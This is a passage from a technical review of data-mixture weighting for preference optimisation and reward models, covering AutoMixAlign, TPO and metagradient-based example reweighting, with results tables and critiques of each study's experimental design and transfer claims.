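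where θ_i are the parameters of specialist i. The inner maximum is the clipping. A pair on which the generalist already has a lower loss than the specialist counts as zero and contributes no gradient, so training on that pair stops.

Clipping each source's average would follow more directly from the aim of matching the specialists, but it would bias the gradient from a small batch. Clipping pair by pair avoids this bias and gives an upper bound on the original objective. The bound is loose for noisy sources because clipping inflates their average excess, as it does in DoReMi. The specialists' losses also come from pairs they trained on for three epochs, so memorised labels could distort those losses.

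The first variant, AMA-R, draws equal numbers of pairs from each task on average and applies the weights as loss multipliers. It updates them by exponentiated ascent on the clipped excess loss. The second, AMA-S, uses the weights as sampling probabilities after mixing in 10% of equal weights, so with three tasks, each gets at least a thirtieth of the draws. It updates the weights with EXP3, an algorithm for repeated choices where only the chosen option's result is observed. EXP3 divides each result by the probability of the choice to compensate for seeing rarely chosen options less often.

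This division makes AMA-S shift weight less aggressively than its objective calls for. The division suits training that draws one task per step, but the experiments used batches of 256 pairs, so nearly every batch contained every task. Under the published pseudocode, the weights therefore settle in proportion to the excess losses. Two tasks with excess losses of 0.12 and 0.08 would get weights of about 60% and 40%, whereas a strict worst-case rule would keep moving weight to the first task as long as its excess loss stayed larger.

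For both variants, the gap to the best achievable worst-case loss shrinks as O(1/√T) over T steps, so halving it takes about four times as many steps. For AMA-R, this follows from an existing proof for group DRO. For AMA-S, Corrado and colleagues give a new proof that treats training as a game where one player chooses the weights to raise the loss and the other chooses the parameters to lower it. The proof uses ordinary loss, but this simplification matters little because subtracting a constant from a convex function and clipping the result at zero keeps it convex.

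Convexity is the stronger condition. It holds for a linear model, or when only the last layer of a language model is trained, but not for DPO on all the parameters of a large network. The theorem also assumes a weight step size of 1/(4k) for k tasks, with half of the sampling spread equally across them, while the experiments used a step size of 1 and spread only a tenth equally. The rate is therefore a reason to think the algorithm is sensible, but it guarantees nothing about the trained models.

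### What the experiments found

Corrado and colleagues used Zephyr 7B SFT, a chat model that had not yet had preference training. They trained on Chatbot Arena votes or UltraFeedback for helpfulness, CodeUltraFeedback for coding, and PKU-SafeRLHF for harmlessness. They tested helpfulness with IFEval and AlpacaEval 2, coding with MBPP and HumanEval, and harmlessness with ToxiGen, scored by the share of non-toxic responses. The baselines were sampling in proportion to dataset size, equal sampling, and a plain average of the specialist models' parameters. The table gives the average test score for each combination of datasets.

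| Method | Arena + coding | UltraFeedback + harmlessness | Arena + coding + harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.08 | 31.85 | 39.18 |
| Proportional sampling | 35.14 | 49.37 | 50.95 |
| Equal sampling | 35.47 | 53.21 | 44.96 |
| Averaged specialists | 39.43 | 50.51 | 51.50 |
| AMA-R | 41.75 | 53.50 | 54.38 |
| AMA-S | 40.19 | 53.81 | 53.18 |

Both variants beat all three baselines every time, though by as little as 0.3 points in the second column. The paper's headline gain of "up to 9.42%" is AMA-R's 9.42-point lead over equal sampling in the last column. AMA-R beats proportional sampling, the usual default, by 3.43 points.

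The larger figure is mostly due to the baseline's poor results on the two programming tests, which account for about 94% of the lead. Equal sampling lowered the model's MBPP score from 49.9 before preference training to 27.7, and its HumanEval score from 50.5 to 37.8. AMA-R scored 95.9 on ToxiGen, worse than the 99.9 for proportional sampling.

The same three datasets offer a way to separate the effect of the weights from that of the clipping. Equal sampling amounts to AutoMixAlign with neither, and an appendix to the paper tests each one alone. For AMA-S, the average scores are:

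| | Ordinary loss | Clipped excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, fixed weights | 44.96 | 52.05 |
| Adaptive weights | 51.42 | 53.18 |

Clipping alone adds 7.1 points, adaptive weights alone add 6.5, and the two together add only 8.2. The gains overlap because both methods reduce further training on pairs the model has already learned. Without clipping, the generalist's loss on the coding pairs dropped below the specialist's within half an epoch, and its MBPP score ended slightly below the starting model's. Much of AutoMixAlign's advantage over equal sampling thus seems to come from not overtraining on one source. Limiting how often examples are repeated might be a simpler way to get some of this benefit.

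The evidence for adaptive weights is weaker once clipping is used. They add 1.1 points in AMA-S and 1.8 in AMA-R, with one trained model per method. The fixed-weight versions of AMA-R and AMA-S give a rough idea of the noise, because with equal weights they differ only in how they average a batch. Their overall scores were close, at 52.61 and 52.05, but their AlpacaEval scores were 9.7 and 13.9.

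Corrado and colleagues also tried fixing the weights at their average over an adaptive run, as DoReMi does. This gave 54.09 with loss multipliers, almost as good as fully adaptive AMA-R, but 50.70 with sampling, which is worse than equal weights. They conclude that adaptation is critical, but the two results differ too much to show whether a good fixed mixture would do as well.

The main results favour multipliers over sampling in two of the three combinations, although the work on gradient noise would suggest the opposite. A separate experiment favours sampling, but its design disadvantages AMA-R. It combined 10,000 harmlessness pairs with ten copies of the same 250 coding pairs, and each copy counted as its own task. AMA-R gave harmlessness an eleventh of the draws, or about 1,136 pairs in one epoch, and at most 90% of the trained model's responses were non-toxic. AMA-S moved most of its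 sampling to harmlessness and reached almost 100%. The division into tasks also matters a lot in this setup, because splitting a source into ten gives it ten starting shares.

### No small proxy

AutoMixAlign does not use a smaller proxy, because its specialists are the same size as the generalist and the mixture weights change while the final model trains. It therefore provides no evidence on whether weights found on a small model suit a larger one. It does avoid the need for transfer, using about twice the compute of ordinary DPO, which few searches with full-size trial runs could match. Each specialist sees only its own dataset, so training all of them takes as many updates as one run on the combined data, however many tasks there are. The specialists can also train at the same time.

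Corrado and colleagues suggest that smaller models could supply the reference losses with less compute. This would bring back the transfer problem in a severe form. If a small specialist cannot learn a source of hard pairs, its loss on them stays near 0.693. The large model's DPO loss also starts at 0.693 on every pair, because the model is initially identical to its frozen reference. The clipped excess loss would therefore be close to zero from the first step, and the large model would hardly train on these pairs even if it could learn them easily.

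### Worst case or average

Minimax weighting minimises the loss of the worst source, and an improvement on any other source counts for nothing. In the invented example with two preference sources, the three possible objectives lead to these mixtures:

| Objective | Share of source 1 | Loss on source 1 | Loss on source 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | 0.57 | 0.486 | 0.527 | 0.5065 |
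| Lowest worst-case loss | 0.39 | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.5128 |
| Lowest worst-case excess loss | 0.58 | 0.485 | 0.528 | 0.5065 |

Optimizing for the worst-case raw loss moves weight to source 2 because that source's loss can never fall below 0.50, and this raises the average loss by about 0.006. Subtracting the specialists' losses makes the worst-case mixture almost the same as the mixture with the best average loss.

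That agreement depends on the two sources having similar curves. If nine of ten sources are compatible and the tenth conflicts with them, a worst-case rule would raise the loss on each of the nine by 0.02 to lower the loss on the tenth by 0.03, as long as the tenth remained the worst. The average loss would rise by 0.015, and subtracting a reference loss would not prevent it.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective can lower average performance, and that it offers little when groups are balanced and about equally hard. Their answer is to blend the two goals:

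(1 − χ) Σ_g μ_g L_g + χ max_g L_g

The μ_g are fixed weights, and χ ranges from 0 (the average) to 1 (the worst case). No group's weight can then fall below (1 − χ)μ_g. With two equally weighted groups and χ = 0.2, each keeps at least 40% of the total weight. They leave open how to choose χ. Corrado and colleagues respond with experiments. AutoMixAlign had the highest average in every combination they tried, so it did not sacrifice average performance on those datasets.

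The right objective depends on what the groups are. If they are people, or if one of them is safety, a good average does not make up for a bad result for one group. A bad result on one data source does not matter in itself, so a developer who can specify a target set would do better to optimise for it directly, and keep minimax weights for cases where the target is unknown or every task must reach a minimum standard.

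### TPO and the measured cost of group weights

A third answer, used by Jian and Yang (2026) in *TPO*, is to keep the group weights within a set distance of the groups' shares of the training data. If the limit is 0.1, at most ten percentage points of weight can move between groups, so a group with 3% of the data can get a weight of no more than 13%. Jian and Yang prove that the fitted parameters approach the ideal ones at a rate of roughly n^(−1/4), where n is the size of the smallest group. Halving the error bound would take about 16 times as many pairs in that group. Like the other guarantees, this one covers a simplified, log-linear model.

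TPO adds two more kinds of robustness. It perturbs the numerical representation of each prompt in the direction that raises the loss, and it assumes that up to a fraction ρ of the labels could be wrong. For positive margins, this assumption turns the DPO loss into the noisy-label loss from the start of this section, with ρ in place of ε. The loss is then lowest at a finite margin, log((1 − ρ)/ρ), so training doesn't push the model to become ever more certain about a label.

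Jian and Yang tested the parts separately on short texts about emotions, with six groups ranging from 3% to 40% of the training pairs. The version with group weights alone includes Ramesh and colleagues' method as a special case. The table gives accuracy on new pairs, averaged over three runs, with the test groups either in the training proportions or in equal shares.

| Model and method | Training shares: average | Training shares: worst group | Equal shares: average | Equal shares: worst group |
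|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, DPO | 86.87 | 77.78 | 81.80 | 76.15 |
| Qwen 0.5B, group weights only | 84.90 | 77.27 | 82.96 | 76.76 |
| Qwen 0.5B, full TPO | 86.95 | 85.12 | 84.61 | 81.65 |
| Llama 1B, DPO | 88.75 | 86.19 | 88.23 | 83.44 |
| Llama 1B, group weights only | 89.03 | 87.02 | 88.61 | 83.39 |
| Llama 1B, full TPO | 90.57 | 87.55 | 89.11 | 83.50 |

For Qwen, group weights lowered the average by 2.0 points when the test groups kept their training proportions, a drop well outside the variation between runs (standard deviation about 0.3). The worst group did not benefit. When the test groups had equal shares, the average rose by 1.2 points. Group weights did not hurt Llama but helped it little. Full TPO did better on nearly every measure. For Qwen, most of TPO's gain for the worst group also appeared with the prompt perturbations alone, which do not involve mixture weights.

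TPO does not solve the problem of unequal noise. A developer could assume a higher error rate for a noisier source, but the source's lowest reachable loss would remain high, and the group weights would still rise with it, up to the limit. In another experiment, Jian and Yang flipped between 10% and 40% of the training labels, but they switched off the group weights.

A simple, direct test would be to split a clean dataset at random into two halves, flip 5% of the labels in one and 30% in the other, and train with each weighting rule. Raw-loss weights should drift towards the noisier half, but excess-loss weights should not unless the specialists have memorised the flipped labels. Comparing the specialists' losses on training pairs and new pairs would help check for this.

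## Controlled experiments on reward models

Eleven searches of arXiv found no study that used DoReMi, RegMix, a mixing law or Bayesian optimisation to find source weights for a reward model, though one may exist in company reports or work published outside arXiv. The closest studies use gradients to learn the weights. In *A Tale of Two Problems*, Zhang, Oh and colleagues (2026) learn weights for three artificial sources on a very small reward model. Driss and colleagues learn a separate weight for each of up to 155,577 preference pairs. Theirs is the only study found in those searches that tests whether weights learned on a small reward model help a larger one.

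### Three artificial sources

Zhang and colleagues developed a general algorithm for two-level problems with several competing goals and used reward models as a test case. Their data come from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators scored individual responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The three training sources contain the same prompts and responses, but one is labeled with the coherence scores, one with the verbosity scores and one with random numbers. The reward model is a small neural network that reads an encoding of the text and predicts the score.

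The target has five parts, one for each criterion. The program looks for source weights that minimise

max over s of λ_s f_s

where f_s is the validation loss on criterion s and λ_s is the importance that the developer gives it. This resembles the worst-case objectives for DPO, except that the developer can favour some criteria. Trying different λ traces out the Pareto front, the set of results where no criterion can improve without another getting worse. On the authors' plots, the algorithm covered an area at least 36% larger than three earlier algorithms did, and it finished in about 70 seconds where the fastest of the others took over 500.

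The experiment shows little more than that a gradient-based search over source weights can run on a reward model. The sources differ only in their labels, the loss is squared error instead of the Bradley-Terry loss, and the weights are not transferred to a larger model. Zhang and colleagues report the validation losses but not the learned weights, so it is unclear how much weight the random scores kept. They also fine-tuned language models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on high-scoring and low-scoring responses, but learned the weights separately at each size.

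Tests of similar methods on language models also tend to include a source that is obviously bad. *ScaleBiO* (2024) learns weights for 18 instruction-tuning sources, including nine multilingual datasets that count as irrelevant in the experiment. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses two groups, the preferred and the rejected responses from one preference dataset, and the preferred ones should gain weight. In either case, a developer could find roughly the right weights by looking at the sources.

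### Differentiating through training

The method of Driss and colleagues starts with a weight of one on every pair, trains a reward model, and computes the metagradient, which is how the final target loss would change if each weight were slightly higher. It then raises weights with a negative metagradient, lowers those with a positive one, and sets any weight that would fall below zero to zero.

FastMix uses the same idea over a single training step. Over two steps, with learning rate η and ℓ_i for the loss on pair i, the parameters are

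θ₁ = θ₀ − η Σ_i w_i ∇ℓ_i(θ₀)

θ₂ = θ₁ − η Σ_i w_i ∇ℓ_i(θ₁)

and the effect of one weight on the result is

∂θ₂/∂w_i = −η ∇ℓ_i(θ₁) − η (I − ηH) ∇ℓ_i(θ₀)

Here I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted loss at θ₁. The first term is the pair's direct effect on the second step. The second term is its effect on the first step, as transformed by the second step. The dot product of this vector with the target gradient at θ₂ gives the metagradient. Each further step adds another term and another matrix factor.

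A derivative through the whole training run can have the opposite sign to a one-step derivative. Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0, and the target loss is lowest at 1. Pair A pulls the parameter towards 3 and pair B pulls it towards 0 with equal strength. At the first step, more weight on A moves the parameter towards 1, so a one-step method raises A's weight. But training ends at 1.5, where more weight on A increases the target loss, so a method that uses the derivative through the whole run lowers A's weight. A one-step method would also lower it once the parameter had passed 1, but would wrongly raise it until then.

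Computing the metagradient involves working backwards through training, which requires the model's parameters at every step. Storing them all would take far too much memory, so Driss and colleagues use REPLAY, an existing algorithm that saves some states, recomputes the rest, and gives the exact derivative.

### Updating the weights in segments

One update of the source weights would still require a complete training run. Driss and colleagues therefore divide each run into K segments, usually ten. After each segment, the program computes the metagradient for that segment alone, updates the source weights and continues training. After each full pass through the data, it resets the model but keeps the source weights. With 155,577 pairs in batches of 128, a pass has about 1,215 steps and each of ten segments has about 122.

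The program then looks about 122 steps ahead instead of one, but not to the end of training. Very short segments did much worse. Driss and colleagues suggest this may explain some of the disappointing results from earlier reweighting methods.

The weights also change slowly. In the comparison with data selection methods, each update moves a weight up or down by 0.1, whatever the size of the derivative. A pair appears in only one segment per pass, so its weight stays between 0 and 2 over ten passes.

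The weights do not have to sum to one, although *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization* (2023) describes that constraint as the usual choice for example weights. This probably matters little here, because the optimiser, AdamW, scales each update by the recent size of the gradients, so doubling every weight would leave training almost unchanged.

### Predicting weights from the text

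A list of 155,577 weights is of no use for pairs that arrive later. Driss and colleagues therefore also learn a rule that computes a pair's weight from its text:

w = log(1 + exp(a · φ + b))

The vector φ joins three text embeddings, one for the prompt and one for each response. Each embedding is a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so the rule has 4,608 coefficients in a and one constant b, or 4,609 parameters. The embedding model stays fixed, and the logarithm keeps every weight positive. The chain rule turns the metagradients for the pairs into derivatives with respect to a and b.

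The expression a · φ is a sum of three parts, one for each text. It can give more weight to prompts about programming or to responses in a certain style, but it cannot account for whether a response answers its prompt. The rule therefore works somewhat like a set of source weights based on subject and style instead of dataset name. With about 45,000 human pairs and up to 2,000 mathematics, science and programming pairs, the rule did about as well as individual weights while using about a tenth as many parameters.

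### Adapting to mathematics, science and programming

The main experiments train a reward model from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct for one epoch on Chatbot Arena votes. One target set, STEM, contains 6,796 pairs on mathematics, science and programming, and results are measured on a test set of the same size. The labels come from annotators with relevant expertise and from checks of mathematical correctness.

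With equal weights, the test loss was 0.6631, only slightly better than the 0.693 from predicting 50% for every pair. Learned weights reduced it to 0.5572. If individual losses have a standard deviation of about 0.5, the standard error for 6,796 pairs is about 0.006, so the gain is too large to be explained by sampling noise in the test set.

However, the learned weights use 6,796 STEM labels that the unweighted model does not. In a fairer comparison, Driss and colleagues gave both methods the same labels, with about 33,000 Arena pairs and several amounts of STEM data. At every amount, using 250 STEM pairs to learn the weights and training on the rest gave a lower test loss than training on all of them. A small target set can thus be more useful for choosing weights than as extra training data.

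The loss depends on how confident the model is as well as on which response it prefers. A model that orders 65% of pairs correctly, always by a margin of 0.62, has a loss of about 0.65. With the same ordering and a margin of 2, its loss is about 0.83. Some of the improvement on STEM could therefore come from better-calibrated confidence, which would not help a developer who uses the model only to pick the best of several answers. Measuring test accuracy would show how much of the improvement this explains.

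### Learned weights against data selection

A separate experiment compares learned weights with three selection methods, which estimate each training pair's effect on the target loss and discard the least useful pairs. Learned weights reached a STEM test loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for TRAK, the best of these methods, when it kept 90% of the pairs. In three smaller collections of training data, learned weights beat the best selection method by 0.025 to 0.033.

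Keeping only a tenth of the data gave very poor results, with losses of 1.023 for TRAK, 1.739 for TracIn and 1.764 for influence functions. Losses so far above 0.693 mean that the models were confidently wrong on many pairs. Driss and colleagues suggest that the selected pairs taught the models to judge by length. Their main text describes a skew towards longer responses, but the figures in the appendix show the opposite:

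| Pairs kept | Preferred response is the shorter one |
|---|---|
| All | 40.3% |
| Random 10% | 39.9% |
| Top 10% by TRAK | 45.3% |
| Top 10% by influence functions | 57.2% |
| Top 10% by TracIn | 80.6% |

A model trained on TracIn's selection would thus tend to learn that shorter answers are better. According to the appendix, these counts do not establish that length caused the high losses. Repetition is another possible cause. To keep the number of training steps equal, the experiment copied the selected pairs until they matched the size of the original dataset, so with a tenth of the data the model saw each pair ten times. Reward models often overfit after far fewer passes. The experiment also includes random selections of each size, which are the right comparison for separating the two causes because their pairs are repeated equally often.

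### Bots, synthetic labels and overfitting

In another set of experiments, Driss and colleagues mixed 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as bot or adversarial activity with 10,000 to 100,000 ordinary human pairs. The target was Expert, a set of 3,000 Arena pairs with sophisticated, specialised prompts. The bot data tended to harm unweighted training, most clearly when there were few human pairs. The learned weights of the bot examples fell, and performance recovered in almost all cases.

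Gemini 3 Flash also labeled the Arena pairs. Its choices matched the human votes 68% of the time, though some mismatches must reflect human error or taste. With equal weights, 45,000 human labels gave a better result than 110,000 synthetic ones or both sets together. With learned weights, both sets together did best.

These experiments come close to testing source weights, since each has two separate sources, but they lack a run in which every pair from a source has the same weight. The unweighted combination of human and synthetic labels is 29% human. A developer might have found that a mix that is 60% human beats human labels alone, without weighting individual examples. For the bot data, leaving out the bad source is an obvious alternative.

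In some Expert runs, the method overfit the target pairs. With all 155,577 human pairs, the first few updates lowered the test loss, but later updates lowered only the target loss. The same happened with 60,000 and 100,000 human pairs plus the bots. Overfitting is unsurprising with 52 weights per target pair, compared with 23 for STEM. The linear rule might overfit less because it has far fewer parameters, though its 4,609 parameters still outnumber the Expert target pairs.

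The experiments use another 100 pairs to decide when to stop. With a standard deviation of 0.5 per pair, the average loss on these pairs has a standard error of 0.05. Comparing two stages of the same run is more precise, but a larger set would make it easier to stop before overfitting begins. The Expert test set has only 547 pairs, so small improvements on it are also uncertain.

### Ranking chatbots

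Arena records which chatbot wrote each response, so Driss and colleagues averaged the reward model's scores for each chatbot and compared the resulting ranking with the one from human votes. Spearman correlation has no useful gradient because ranks change in jumps, so they replace each rank with a smooth version:

soft rank of chatbot i = 1 + Σ_{j≠i} σ((u_j − u_i)/τ)

Here u_i is the average score of chatbot i, and τ controls the smoothing. With τ = 0.25, average scores of 2, 1 and 0 give soft ranks of 1.02, 2.00 and 2.98. The target is the ordinary correlation between the soft ranks from the two rankings.

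| Training loss | Target for the weights | Rank correlation | Average error in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | None, equal weights | 0.541 | 7.91 |
| Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry loss | 0.565 | 7.67 |
| Soft rank correlation | None, equal weights | 0.325 | 9.05 |
| Bradley-Terry | Soft rank correlation | 0.625 | 7.31 |

Rank correlation worked well for choosing the weights but badly as a direct training objective. The pattern held when Driss and colleagues repeated the main comparison on nine other sets of held-out chatbots. The median correlation was 0.83 with equal weights, 0.88 with weights chosen for Bradley-Terry loss and 0.95 with weights chosen for ranking.

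In a further experiment, they learned the linear rule on 50,000 pairs and used it to weight all 92,000 in the training set. The correlation rose from 0.648 to 0.915, close to the 0.925 reached with individual weights. The unweighted results in these three experiments range from 0.541 to 0.83, so only comparisons within an experiment are meaningful. A reward model can also rank chatbots well even if it judges single responses poorly, because many individual errors cancel in the averages.

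### What the search costs

The search needs far more compute than ordinary training. With about 77,000 human pairs and the STEM target, it took 58.3 GPU-hours to at least match every selection method that used less compute. With 30,000 human pairs and the bot data, it took 48.8 GPU-hours. These comparisons slightly favor the selection methods, because their compute totals exclude finding the best fraction of data to keep.

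If a pair is about 1,500 tokens long, training a 7-billion-parameter model for one pass over 77,000 pairs takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or three to four hours on a recent GPU. On similar hardware, a search of 58 GPU-hours would use as much compute as about 15 such runs. A developer with only a few sources could use those runs to try hand-set mixtures instead. Learned weights make more sense when the developer can reuse them many times, or when the useful pairs are scattered across sources.

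### Transfer to larger reward models

For the transfer test, Driss and colleagues combined about 45,000 human pairs with 5,000 STEM pairs. They learned the weights on the 0.5-billion-parameter model, froze them, and trained reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for one epoch each, without computing metagradients at those sizes. Both individual weights and the linear rule gave a lower STEM loss than equal weights at all three sizes. They then applied the same linear rule to the full set of 155,577 human pairs, most of which had not been used to learn it, and it again beat equal weights at every size.

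The result supports the first of the three meanings of transfer, that the weights beat a baseline. It does not show that they are the best weights for the larger models, because nobody learned weights at 7 billion parameters for comparison. If compute grows in proportion to model size, repeating the 58-hour search at 7 billion parameters would take about 800 GPU-hours, while repeating it at 1.5 billion would take about three times the compute of the original search. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model once with its own learned weights and once with those from the 0.5-billion-parameter model would give a first estimate of how much performance is lost by learning the weights on the smaller model.

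Driss and colleagues show the transfer results in a figure without listing the values. The size of the gains matters because a gain that shrank steadily as models grew might disappear in a larger model. All the models belong to the Qwen 2.5 family. Djuhera and colleagues found that one programming dataset harmed a Llama model but not a Qwen model of similar size, so weights learned on Qwen may not suit other families.

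The success may simply come from giving STEM pairs more weight, since the target was STEM loss. STEM pairs made up 10% of the combined data, and doubling their weight would raise their share to 18%, which might help at every model size. A third version of the 7-billion-parameter run, with the STEM share raised by hand, would test whether the learned weights add anything beyond that.

STEM also includes pairs of one correct and one incorrect mathematical solution, which may be too hard for a small model to learn from. The transferred weights could therefore outperform equal weights but still give the hardest pairs too little weight.

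Older results suggest that this is a real possibility. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) fits the accuracy of reward models trained on one helpfulness dataset with

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of pairs. If the logarithms are natural, going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters adds about 1.8 percentage points and doubling the data adds about 1.0. On another preference dataset, however, behaviour changed sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. If one source follows a smooth curve and another has a sudden jump, their relative value depends on model size. Small models have improved a great deal since 2022, so the jump may now come at a smaller size.

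*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds more regular behaviour in Qwen 3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The same form of curve fits all three as the number of comparisons grows from 600 to 300,000. But all the labels come from one large reward model, so the experiment does not compare sources. The design would suit a test of source mixtures, because a researcher could create sources by adding known amounts of label noise and would still have the correct label for every pair.

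The dataweighting study has seven authors, who all list an affiliation with Hiddenweights or Arena, and some also with UCLA, Stanford or Carnegie Mellon. Arena supplied the human votes, the bot examples and the Expert set. The STEM labels came from other organisations, which makes the STEM results somewhat more independent. Replication by another group would still be valuable.

### A theorem about biased labels

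Driss and colleagues also prove, for linear regression rather than reward models, that learned weights can beat fine-tuning on the target data. Each example has two informative features and a very large number of weak, irrelevant ones, and the correct label equals the first informative feature. About half of the training labels are correct. The rest are too high by δ when the second informative feature is positive and too low by δ when it is negative.

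More training data cannot remove this bias. The fitted model gives the second feature a coefficient of about 0.4δ, however many examples it sees. Fine-tuning on n′ correct target examples reduces the error but leaves an expected squared error of at least

(1/2π) · (λ / (λ + n′))² · δ²

where λ measures the combined strength of the irrelevant features. The idealised version of dataweighting instead tries every subset of a fixed size, smaller than half of the training data, and keeps the one with the lowest target loss. Its error goes to zero as the training set grows, even with as few as four target examples.

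No real program can try every subset, and the theorem does not guarantee that metagradients will find a good one. The guaranteed gap can also be tiny. For λ = 1, it is about 0.006δ² with four target examples but only 0.0000025δ² with 250. The experiment that divided STEM pairs between training and choosing weights is therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

A related result in the appendix is that choosing a subset can help even when the training data has no label errors, if the features vary differently in the target data than in the training data. If they vary in the same way, the best subset in the appendix's example does no better than training on all the data and then fine-tuning.

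### From example weights to source weights

Converting source weights into example weights requires only one multiplier per source, as in Su and colleagues' length correction. They recompute the multipliers for each small batch, and if a domain is missing from a batch, its share goes to the others. A domain with a target of one third that appears in only 80% of batches would therefore get about 27% of the total weight.

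A developer can also convert the learned weights of individual pairs into source weights by adding up the weights in each source and dividing by the total for all sources. Suppose 45,000 human pairs have an average weight of 1.1. Half of 110,000 synthetic pairs have a weight of 1.0, and the other half, which have worse labels, have a weight of 0.2. The totals are 49,500 for the human pairs and 66,000 for the synthetic pairs, so the source weights are 43% and 57%, compared with 29% and 71% before weighting.

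This keeps the balance between the sources but loses the distinction between good and bad synthetic labels. With the example weights, the worse half supplies a sixth of the synthetic weight. With source weights it supplies half. For a source s with n_s pairs and total weight W_s, the loss of detail changes the gradient by

Σ_i w_i ∇ℓ_i − W_s · (average ∇ℓ_i) = n_s · Cov(w_i, ∇ℓ_i)

where the sum, average and covariance are over the pairs in s. Summing is therefore harmless when the weights within each source are nearly constant, or vary in a way that has nothing to do with the gradients. It does most damage when the weights separate good pairs from bad ones.

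*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives a case where example weights can do something that no source weight can. Suppose that clean labels would favour response 1 over response 2 with probability p, but noisy labels favour it with probability q. Give a weight of g₁ to labels for response 1 and g₂ to labels for response 2. A model that minimises the weighted loss then prefers response 1 with probability

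q g₁ / (q g₁ + (1 − q) g₂)

If p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, setting g₁ to 3.86 times g₂ restores the learned probability to 0.9. The paper proves that ideal weights can make this correction for every pair, though finding them exactly would require knowing the clean probabilities. A source weight multiplies g₁ and g₂ by the same factor, so the factor cancels. It can reduce a noisy source's influence relative to other sources, but it cannot correct the noise within that source.

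For the same reason, summed weights are not necessarily the best source weights. The synthetic source in the example received 57% partly because the weights on individual examples had suppressed its bad half. With the bad half restored to full weight, the best share for that source is probably lower. A developer could start from the summed weights and search a few nearby mixtures.

Summing the learned weights could make transfer more reliable because independent random errors mostly cancel. If each weight has an independent random error of 0.5, the average over 10,000 pairs has an error of 0.005. But summing does not help if the small model undervalues a whole source because the pairs are too hard for it, since those errors are all in the same direction.

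A test at 7 billion parameters could separate the two effects by comparing models trained with equal weights, the full example weights and the summed source weights. A fourth model could use the example weights shuffled among the pairs within each source, which keeps each source's total but breaks the link between a weight and its pair. If the summed weights kept most of the gain, the transfer result would also apply to mixture weights. If the gain disappeared, the result would hold only for example weights.
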